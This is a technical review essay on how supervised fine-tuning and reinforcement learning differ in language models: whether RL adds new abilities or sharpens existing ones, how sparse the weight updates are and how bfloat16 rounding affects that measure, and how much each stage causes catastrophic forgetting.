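Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered examples maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective. They rewrite the expected reward as an average over the source of the examples, multiplying each reward by the ratio of the model's current probability for the example to the source's probability for it. Applying the inequality *x* ≥ 1 + log *x* to this ratio gives a lower bound that matches the SFT objective, up to constants.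 The bound is tight when the ratio is 1, as it is when a model begins training on its own samples, and loosens as the model moves away from the source.

They illustrate the problem with a choice between two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right lever always does. A player who pulls them equally often will collect twice as many successes from the right. A model fine-tuned on those successes will pull right two-thirds of the time and succeed five-sixths of the time on average, whereas RL would train the model to pull right every time. Keeping only the successes discarded the failures, which were the evidence that the left lever was worse.

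Qin and Springenberg solve this by giving more weight to examples that the model has become more likely to produce, and the model then learns to pull right every time. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter language model this way on 1,000 worked solutions. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics contest, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT, a difference of three problems. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a related limit of training without negative examples, which keeps a model close to the distribution that produced its data. Developers have to draw new samples before the model can move much further.

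SFT therefore comes close to RL if the examples are the model's own successes and developers keep replacing them with new ones. If a person or a stronger model writes the examples, the lower bound is still meaningful, but the examples can contain answers that the model would almost never sample on its own.

Swamy (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asks why RL from human preferences often beats fine-tuning directly on the same preferences, even though sampling from a model adds no information by itself. The best-supported answer is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. A reward model can learn to judge from relatively little data, and RL then only has to search among the models it scores highly. Two methods can therefore learn different things from the same preferences, even when both use the same gradient descent.

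### How much of the work does pretraining do?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives admittedly made-up figures for a model asked to produce a difficult mathematical proof. With random weights, the model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a correct one. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human or AI preferences raises it to 1%, and RL on checkable tasks raises it to 30%.

Pretraining contributes about 156 bits, preference training 3.3 and RL 4.9, where each bit doubles the probability. Pretraining supplies about 95% of the total. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly favours some of the patterns learned in pretraining over others and does little to develop new ones. He allows that this may change if developers scale up RL far enough.

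The measure favours pretraining because it counts everything a model must learn to write at all. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has roughly a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing any particular ten-token answer. Most real proofs are much longer, so pretraining's share would be even larger, but many of those bits would reflect ordinary grammar and notation. Somebody who needs one proof would give RL more credit, because it raises the model's success rate from 1% to almost a third.

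The figures also assume that the pretrained model already finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for RL to reinforce it. If the probability were 10⁻¹², RL would almost never sample a correct proof to reinforce. Whether Byrnes is right therefore depends on how often a pretrained model is already likely enough to produce a useful solution for RL to find it.

### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

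Researchers usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more probable, the base model (the model before RL) should catch up given enough attempts.

RL often makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RL and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 10% to 19%, but with 256 attempts the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a smaller model got right only after RL. The base model had solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average single-attempt success rate was already 23.5%. Raising that rate to 100%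 would take only about two bits, which fits Byrnes's picture of a small final push.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they were trained from. When the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change came from whether a model finished within it. With a looser limit, the RL models were mainly more reliable. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain, after subtracting cases that went the other way. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and 3.5% of those wins held up.

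Sharpening can still involve more than making a model's preferred answers more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried a sampling method that does only that to a base model, and it gave no consistent gain on AIME. They then let the base model write each answer but took the RL model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the RL model alone. RL had taught the model useful choices at particular points, and cruder methods did not reproduce them. For example, forcing the base model to write "Wait", a word the RL model often used before checking its work, cut the base model's accuracy by more than half.

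In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested where such choices come from by varying only the SFT solutions. They used arithmetic puzzles in a scrambled number system. Some puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result, and others did the reverse. One model learned to reason forwards from the start, another backwards from the end, and a third saw both strategies. All three scored about 80% after SFT. The same RL on harder puzzles then raised the model with both strategies to at least 95%, while the forward-only model levelled off near 60% and the backward-only model near 50%. Through RL, the model with both strategies learned which one suited each puzzle, but the other two did not learn the strategy they lacked.

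Some studies do find new abilities. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 96.3% and the SFT model it started from solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model didn't, and missed one that the SFT model solved. *KARL* (2026) found that an AI agent that searches for information scored higher with the best of two attempts than its base model did with the best of sixteen. Sixteen attempts is a weak test, though, since the RL model of Zhang, Lu and colleagues was still ahead at 128. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed 64 attempts and found a smaller gain. In the problem category that mattered most for its test, the RL agent solved 81%, the base agent 77% and an SFT agent 73%.

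Evidence from inside a model is similarly mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal features associated with reasoning. RL strengthened many that the base model already had, but 13 appeared only during RL. A new feature is not necessarily a new ability, since it might be another way to solve problems the model could already solve.

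Sharpening small steps can also produce a solution that is new in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates abilities by improving simple steps until a model can chain them together. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the long one about 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would almost certainly fail the whole problem in all of 256 attempts.

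In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found when this happens by controlling everything their small models read. They pretrained the models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. On problems of that length, RL improved the models' first attempts but not pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 on longer problems by as much as 42 percentage points. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard was less effective.

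In another experiment, RL needed a small amount of relevant pretraining data to carry the model's skills over to an unfamiliar context. It failed when simple problems set in that context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained the model on a small set of worked solutions from a teacher model, and then ran RL. After three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Their method also adjusted the difficulty of the RL problems, so the worked solutions may not explain the whole gain. The result still fits the three-answer example, where a demonstration can make C common enough for RL to reinforce.

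Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so Byrnes's caveat about much larger RL runs may still hold. The evidence does show that the two stages have different limits when they start from the same weights. SFT can introduce a strategy that somebody else knows, while RL has to build on what the model already does at least occasionally.

### How much a model stores per token

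In their conversation about evolution and pretraining, Karpathy suggested to Patel that in-context learning might run a small form of gradient descent inside the network. Patel then raised the objection's central question from the other side, asking, "If it's the same algorithm, what could be different?" He proposed that the difference could be how much a model stores for each token it reads.

Patel's example was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its weights can hold about 0.07 bits of information per training token. When the model reads a prompt, it keeps intermediate results for every token in a temporary store called the KV cache, which grows by about 320 kilobytes per token. Patel put the difference at 35 million-fold. Karpathy agreed, comparing what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the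 KV cache to working memory.

The comparison exaggerates how much more the model learns from a prompt. Those 320 kilobytes are storage space, and the model could recompute all of them from its weights and the text. Picking one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes only about 17 bits, so the cache can't contain more than about 17 bits of information per token about the text. That is still more than 200 times the figure for pretraining, though the cache normally lasts only as long as the conversation.

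Patel compared training with reading a prompt, but similar arithmetic shows how SFT differs from RL. A demonstration of C gives the three-answer model about 4.3 bits, because the model had assigned C a probability of one in twenty. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per attempt, however long the answer is. If only C passes, the average is about 0.29 bits, because the model nearly always fails and each failure provides little information.

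## Which weights change in fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning

RL gives a model less information per attempt than SFT does, and it also appears to change much less of the network. Researchers measure these changes by comparing copies of a model saved before and after each stage. If the two stages were a single channel, they should change the weights in similar ways. The changes differ, although part of the difference comes from how computers round numbers.

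### How much of the network changes

The usual measure of how many weights change is update sparsity, the share of weights that have the same value before and after a training stage. If RL changes 1.4 billion of a model's 7 billion weights, the update sparsity is 80%. Update sparsity does not reflect how far each weight moves, and it is of little use for pretraining, which starts from random weights.

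Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of publicly released models before and after each training stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% unchanged.

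| Model | Method | Weights unchanged | Learns from answers it writes during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% | Yes |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | Yes |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | 76.9% | No |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | No |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | No |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 86.5% | No |
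| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | No |

DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO learn from a fixed set of answers that somebody has already compared or rated, so they count as RL only in a loose sense. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a stronger case, since its developers applied RL to a pretrained model with no SFT in between, for more than 8,000 steps.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports nearly the same ranges, 70% to 95% for RL and about 5% to 15% for SFT. It closely repeats the earlier study and gets some algorithms' names wrong (it expands GRPO as "Gated PPO"), so it adds little independent support.

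RL changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix across the network. The exception was the layer normalization weights, which rescale signals and stayed almost entirely the same. The changes were also close to full rank. A matrix of changes has low rank if a few patterns can reproduce it, as when every row is a multiple of the same row. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank was over 99% of the maximum.

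They then returned to the starting weights and repeated the training for two of the methods, DPO and PRIME, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The new models scored at least as well on every test, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its final value in the first run. Training the other weights had contributed almost nothing, although identifying the weights that mattered required a full training run.

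### Whose answers the model learns from

The reward may not be what causes this sparsity, since fine-tuning a model on its own successes starts out much like RL. Mukherjee and colleagues compared SFT and DPO on familiar and unfamiliar answers, with these shares of weights left unchanged:

| Method | Answers close to what the model already writes | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 91.2% | 6.8% |
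| DPO | 81.4% | About 7% |

The source of the answers mattered far more than the method. The four cells come from different models and training runs, so the comparison is rough. A separate GRPO experiment compared training with and without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting point. In that experiment, 69.8% of weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

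*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separated the source of the data from the reward by studying on-policy distillation. In this method, the model in training writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for every token. The answers come from the model itself, as in RL, but the feedback is as detailed as in SFT and there is no reward. In a matched comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation left 83.0% of weights unchanged, compared with 26.6% for SFT. The teacher, DeepScaleR, had kept 77.9% of its weights unchanged during its own RL training.

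Distillation also changed 51.8% of the weights that RL had changed, compared with 17.0% expected by chance. The distillation changes were full rank, but much of their effect came from a few directions. When Yu and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of directions and rescaled the change to its original size, the model kept all its gains in reasoning, but the same treatment failed for SFT.

One RL model in the study, JustRL, did not fit the pattern. Only 34.7% of its weights were unchanged, close to the 29.0% for the matching SFT run. But when JustRL was the teacher, distillation left 69.8% of the student's weights unchanged.

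A change of data is enough to produce a very different trace under the same optimizer. The objection's third premise, that the stages differ mainly in data and objective, therefore understates how much they differ. But the main division is between training on the model's own answers and training on answers written by people, which only partly matches the division between RL and SFT.

### How rounding hides small changes

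Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training with more precise 32-bit numbers in *RL's Razor*, a study mainly about forgetting. The models performed identically, but the weight updates were no longer sparse.

Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart. A weight of that size must move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different value, and a typical RL step moves it by about 0.000003 or less. Changing the rounded value would therefore take around 20 steps in the same direction.

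In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured the effect in five models from three families. At each step, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes can add up until they alter the bfloat16 value.

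The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, had the most influence on sparsity in their experiments. Developers typically choose a lower rate for RL than for SFT because large steps make RL unstable. Differences in sparsity between released SFT and RL models may therefore partly reflect the learning rate. Updates stayed sparse even when the model wrote new answers only every 32 steps, with more than 98.5% of weights unchanged from one step to the next.

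In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the original count can also miss real changes in small weights. It uses a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, but the gaps between bfloat16 values shrink as the numbers get smaller. If a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, it is counted as unchanged, although the change is about 134 times the gap between bfloat16 values near 0.000001.

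With a tolerance scaled to each weight, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. For DeepScaleR, the figure was 53.8%, compared with 77.9% under the fixed tolerance. The gap between the stages was still substantial, but raising the learning rate largely removed the sparsity of RL's updates.

### A three-step explanation

Rounding hides small changes, but it does not explain why RL's changes are small or why the visible ones appear where they do. Zhu and colleagues propose a three-step explanation.

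The first is a limit on how far each update can shift the model's behaviour. RL reweights answers that the model already gives, and common algorithms also restrict large changes in their probability. Suppose the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after an update is at most *K*. For small updates, the overall size of the weight change Δ then satisfies approximately:

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2*K*/*μ*)

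Here *μ* describes how sensitive the outputs are to the least influential weight change that the update could make. Cutting *K* to a quarter halves the maximum weight change. But the limit is only tight if *μ* is reasonably large. Some weight changes in a large network barely affect its outputs, and the formula allows those to be large.

The second step determines which directions in a weight matrix change. A matrix amplifies signals much more in some directions than in others, and changing the strongest, or principal, directions would disturb the model most. On this account, the structure that pretraining left in the weights steers RL away from those directions, while SFT, which pulls the model towards outside answers, changes them more. In Qwen3-8B, the principal directions rotated only slightly during RL but substantially during SFT. The third step is rounding, which hides many of the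 small changes that remain.

If the pretrained weights largely determine which weights RL changes, RL runs that start from the same model should change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five such runs with different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, of the weights that at least one of two runs changed, about 58% were changed by both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. The overlap is consistent but fairly modest.

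They also trained a model with half of its main weights frozen. Training only the principal weights gave an average score of 53.8% on four mathematics tests. Training only the other half gave 55.4%, and training everything gave 57.4%. The difference between the halves is in the predicted direction but small. Counting which weights changed is weaker evidence, because principal weights tend to be large and bfloat16 hides more of the changes in large weights.

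For a more direct test, they rearranged two layers of a Qwen3-4B model without changing what it computed. In both layers, they multiplied one matrix by a rotation and adjusted the next matrix to undo it. In one layer, they also shuffled the attention heads, the parallel units that pick out relevant parts of the text. After RL, the overlap between the weights that changed in this model and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance level in the rearranged layers and stayed high in the others.

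Since the model's behaviour was the same before training, the location of the changes must depend on how pretraining arranged the weights. The test is weaker evidence that this arrangement steers RL away from the principal directions, because shuffling the heads would reduce the overlap even if RL changed the same heads, which would be in different positions.

### Comparing separate RL runs

Two runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways. If one run raises two weights by 1, and another raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1, both change the same weights, but the changes are orthogonal, meaning their directions are at right angles. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two pairs of RL models, each pair with a shared starting point, and found that the changes within each pair were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer.

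They interpret the near-orthogonality of the weight changes as a sign that separate RL runs find different shortcuts to the same skill. But two random lists of millions of numbers will also be nearly orthogonal, so the result mainly rules out close agreement between the runs.

The contrast with SFT is clearer when researchers merge two models by averaging their weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two SFT models scored 86.8% and 86.2%, and their merged model scored 94.2%. Two RL models scored 87.3% and 90.8%, but their merged model scored only 82.4%. But SFT models do not always merge well. Two smaller SFT models averaged 49.0% on a harder test, and their merged model scored 45.3%.

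Wu and colleagues also found that SFT and RL both mostly changed the middle layers of 7-billion-parameter models. SFT made significant changes to the output head as well, the final matrix that turns the model's internal signals into a score for each token, but RL rarely changed it.

RL changes more weights the longer it runs. Saved copies of two smaller models showed this increase during PPO training, although accuracy rose and fell. In the 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the share of unchanged weights also declined during a PRIME run, then levelled off near 80%. Longer training may explain some of the lower shares of unchanged weights that Zhu and colleagues found. Two versions of a model with an unusually long RL run had 38.4% and 36.3% of their weights unchanged, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% for three other RL models from the same starting point.

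Using the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues list one SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one RL model with only 46.5%, so the share of unchanged weights does not reliably show which stage produced a model.

### The same lesson with a different trace

SFT and RL both usually use AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight and follows a running average of recent gradients. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW during RL with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does neither. In Qwen3-8B, the share of weights that RL left unchanged rose from 91.3% to 99.99%. The changes were also simpler, with about 26% of the possible directions accounting for nearly all of their size, compared with 88% under AdamW. The average score on six tests was nearly the same, at 55.6% with AdamW and 55.8% with plain stochastic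 gradient descent.

This change of optimizer affected the number of altered weights by a much larger factor than switching from SFT to RL usually does. But the model learned about equally well with either optimizer, so the number of altered weights is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. The result therefore supports the objection's focus on the update rule less than it might seem to.

In the experiments, the same optimizer also behaved differently in different stages. During SFT with AdamW, each new gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the running average, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal). During RL, the similarity was −0.007. Steps in a constant direction add up until they cross a rounding threshold, while steps in changing directions largely cancel out. This may be another reason RL visibly changes fewer weights.

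A training stage can leave a distinctive trace in the weights without being a separate carrier of values. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern of small rotations and mostly untouched principal directions in models trained on mathematics, web research and human preferences. Someone who saw only that pattern could not tell whether a model had learned to solve equations or to follow instructions in the way people prefer.

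RL's weight changes are also specific to the pretrained weights they adjust. Adding them to a network that has the same abilities but stores them differently would probably not pass on what the first network learned, whereas a baker can teach a recipe to someone whose brain is wired differently from her own.

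## How much each stage erases of what came before

RL usually changes fewer weights than SFT, but even a small change can damage an ability the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Learning can't damage a person's DNA this way, but fine-tuning can overwrite anything pretraining left in the weights. If the training stages were a single channel, a model should lose about as much old ability learning a new skill in one stage as in another.

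### The same task learned in two ways

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of one small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on a new task, which was mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. For each task, they used the same questions for SFT and RL. Larger models wrote the example solutions for SFT in mathematics and chemistry. RL used a reward of 1 or 0, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

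A gentle training run forgets little but also learns little, so the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could reach. The RL models improved at the new task while their scores on the old benchmarks barely moved. The SFT models lost more as they improved, most steeply in mathematics. The models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs also changed less under RL. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task.

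In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in test scores. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the SFT examples. The losses below are average percentage-point drops in scores on tasks the models weren't trained on, and a negative loss is an improvement.

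| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
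| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction following better than RL did, which may explain some of the greater loss of earlier abilities there. It can't explain the Countdown results, where RL taught both models more than SFT did and caused no such loss. Later work has also found that RL erases less than SFT. *GFT* reports this for a small mathematics model. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models trained by RL on one task after another forgot little, and that replacing RL with SFT brought the forgetting back.

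### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers to the new questions have moved from those of the starting model. They measure the distance with KL divergence:

KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*) = Σ *p*₀(answer) × log[*p*₀(answer) / *p*(answer)]

Here *p*₀ is the starting model's probability for an answer, *p* is the trained model's, and the sum covers all possible answers. The result is large when training has made the model's old answers much less likely. The calculation needs only questions from the new task, so developers can do it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

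Testing this properly takes many training runs, so the experiment used a tiny network that classifies images. The network first learned from 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. It was then fine-tuned to answer each digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2 and 8 would all be correct for a picture of a 4. Forgetting was measured as the drop in its accuracy on clothing. A simple curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and RL and SFT fell on the same curve. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

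The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, or an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit.

That comparison understates the support for the proposed law because it pools 18 training runs on three tasks with very different KL values, from 0.4 for one RL run on general knowledge to 1,255 for an SFT run on Countdown. Shenfeld and colleagues make their claim about one new task at a time. When calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlation is about 0.75 for instruction following and about 0.90 for each of the other two, though each task has only six runs.

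Even within a task, the law separates RL from SFT better than it ranks different kinds of SFT. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, using either its own correct answers or a larger model's. The model trained on its own answers stayed closer to its starting point (a KL divergence of 39, versus 48 for the other) but lost more (34.6 points, versus 28.9).

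### Separating the data from the algorithm

RL's advantage could come from its on-policy data, meaning answers that the model writes in its current state, or from its use of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations on the chemistry task:

| Who writes the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
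| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. Forgetting therefore depended mostly on where the answers came from, and little on whether the method also learned from wrong ones. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just generated, so it could just as well be called SFT, even though it forgot as little as GRPO.

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Dropping its KL penalty changed little, except when Llama models learned instruction following. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with others in its group, also caused little forgetting, but this may be partly because it taught the models less than GRPO did.

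Shenfeld and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the solution closest to the starting model, out of all solutions that always succeed. In the three-answer example with B and C both correct, the closest solution drops A and keeps B and C at their original ratio of five to one. Ordinary gradient steps only approximate this, because they also increase the ratio of B to C. The theorem uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the proposed law, but that direction predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment (R² of 0.93).

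If closeness is what matters, SFT should do as well as RL when given the right examples. In the digit experiment, the researchers could calculate the ideal labels. For each image, they took the starting model's probabilities for the digits of the correct parity and scaled them up to total 100%. SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities retained more than RL did.

A language model's own correct answers should provide nearly the same ideal target, yet they caused surprisingly heavy forgetting in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question before training began and kept the correct ones. So few answers may represent the full distribution poorly, and aggressive training on them may move the model well past that distribution. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less, even with more training.

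When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, SFT on those answers matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Small departures from fully on-policy data seem to be harmless, but answers from before training are too out of date to work as well.

### SFT on answers produced by RL

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, kept the SFT method and its settings the same and changed only the text. In one experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve new mathematics problems. These are its scores, in percent:

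| Training | New mathematics problems | School mathematics (old) | Instruction following (old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 90.1 | 80.6 |
| RL | 49.3 | 90.2 | 80.5 |
| SFT on final answers alone | 30.3 | 21.8 | 57.2 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's worked solutions | 45.0 | 85.8 | 64.4 |
| SFT on an RL-trained model's worked solutions | 53.4 | 90.3 | 80.0 |

SFT on solutions from the RL-trained model taught more than RL did and preserved old abilities about equally well. Chen and colleagues likewise found that SFT on text generated during an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL did.

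Zhang and colleagues also used jigsaw puzzles, in which a model that reads images had to put nine shuffled pieces of a picture in order. The smaller of their two models began at 0%. RL raised it to 66% in 27,360 steps, while SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions raised it to 70% in 2,670. Before training, the model could find a described object in a photograph 88.8% of the time. This fell to 88.4% after RL, 84.6% after SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions, 74.2% after SFT on GPT-4o's solutions, and 6.1% after SFT on bare answers. The last figure exaggerates the damage, since models trained on bare answers often gave locations in the format of a jigsaw answer.

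The training text didn't need to come from a successful RL run. After one pass of RL, the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. The researchers paired its reasoning with the correct answers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those pairs. That copy did about as well on both the puzzles and the old tasks as one trained on solutions from the finished RL run.

These experiments count against both sides of the original argument. The objection treats the stages as one channel, but teaching a model the same lesson erases far more of its earlier learning when someone else wrote the text. The difference depends on the source of the text, not on whether developers call the stage SFT or RL. A supervised stage can preserve earlier learning as well as RL does without any change to its optimizer or objective. Source of information is therefore a better way to divide the channels than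 stage name, at least for persistence.

### Why unfamiliar text erases more

How much a model forgets seems to depend on how familiar the training text is to it, not simply on who wrote the text. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B, from a different family, forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B, which was already more likely to reason as its teacher did. Qwen3-14B also beat the RL models on one difficult science test. Familiarity is a matter of degree, so it doesn't provide a sharp boundary like the one between genes and culture.

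Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. For a small training step of size *η* on text *u*, the effect on the probability of another text *v* is approximately:

Δ log *p*(*v*) = *η* ∇ log *p*(*u*) · ∇ log *p*(*v*)

Swapping *u* and *v* leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so practising *u* helps or harms *v* exactly as much as practising *v* would help or harm *u*. If learning *v* in pretraining also made *u* more likely, then later training on *u* should reinforce *v*. Text to which the model assigns low probability is more often text that earlier training made less likely, and learning such text should weaken what that training taught. This assumes that the relation between the two texts stays fairly stable during training, which Zhang and colleagues' measurements support.

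Much of the damage may come from a small share of tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT data contains many tokens to which the model assigned very low probability while confidently predicting something else. Such tokens are rare in the model's own answers. When the researchers excluded tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and uncertainty, forgetting almost disappeared.

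### Evidence that on-policy data is not enough

Some of the apparent difference in forgetting between SFT and RL comes from how researchers choose their training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that SFT runs within three percentage points of the best score on a new task could differ sharply in how much forgetting they caused. Choosing the learning rate by the new task alone can therefore make SFT show more forgetting than necessary. This is less of a problem for Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting, than for Chen and colleagues, whose main comparison used one learning rate per model size.

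Self-distillation is harder for the on-policy explanation to account for. It works like on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is a second copy of the model that is also given a demonstration or feedback. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found that this caused substantially less forgetting than SFT. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO.

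Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested the second of these methods on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and got the opposite result. By the end, one version scored 9.9% on tool use, down from 48.9% before any training, and another fell almost to zero. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

Wang and colleagues point out that the copy with extra information may favour one style of solution even when others would work equally well. The model in training writes the answers, but the target for each token reflects information that model doesn't have. How much earlier training persists therefore depends on the source and detail of the feedback, as well as on the source of the answers.

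RL also causes forgetting when the tasks are unfamiliar enough. Chen and colleagues saw this in a simulation when the new behaviour lay far from anything the model already did. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports it in a 4-billion-parameter model that learned five recent visual reasoning tasks in sequence. With GRPO, the model averaged 59.3% when tested on each task just after learning it, and 48.5% on the same tasks at the end. With SFT, the average fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

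Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should measure KL divergence on the old tasks, because drift there causes forgetting. Drift on the new task is a good substitute only when the tasks are similar. They also added a penalty for moving the weights that had changed most during earlier tasks. This raised the final average to 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best ordinary RL method. Developers can therefore change how much RL erases without changing who writes the answers.

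Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that an RL model forgot less than an SFT model even though its KL divergence from the starting point was larger. This is not a clean counterexample to the proposed law, because they studied one small model, ran RL on top of SFT, and measured the divergence on old tasks.

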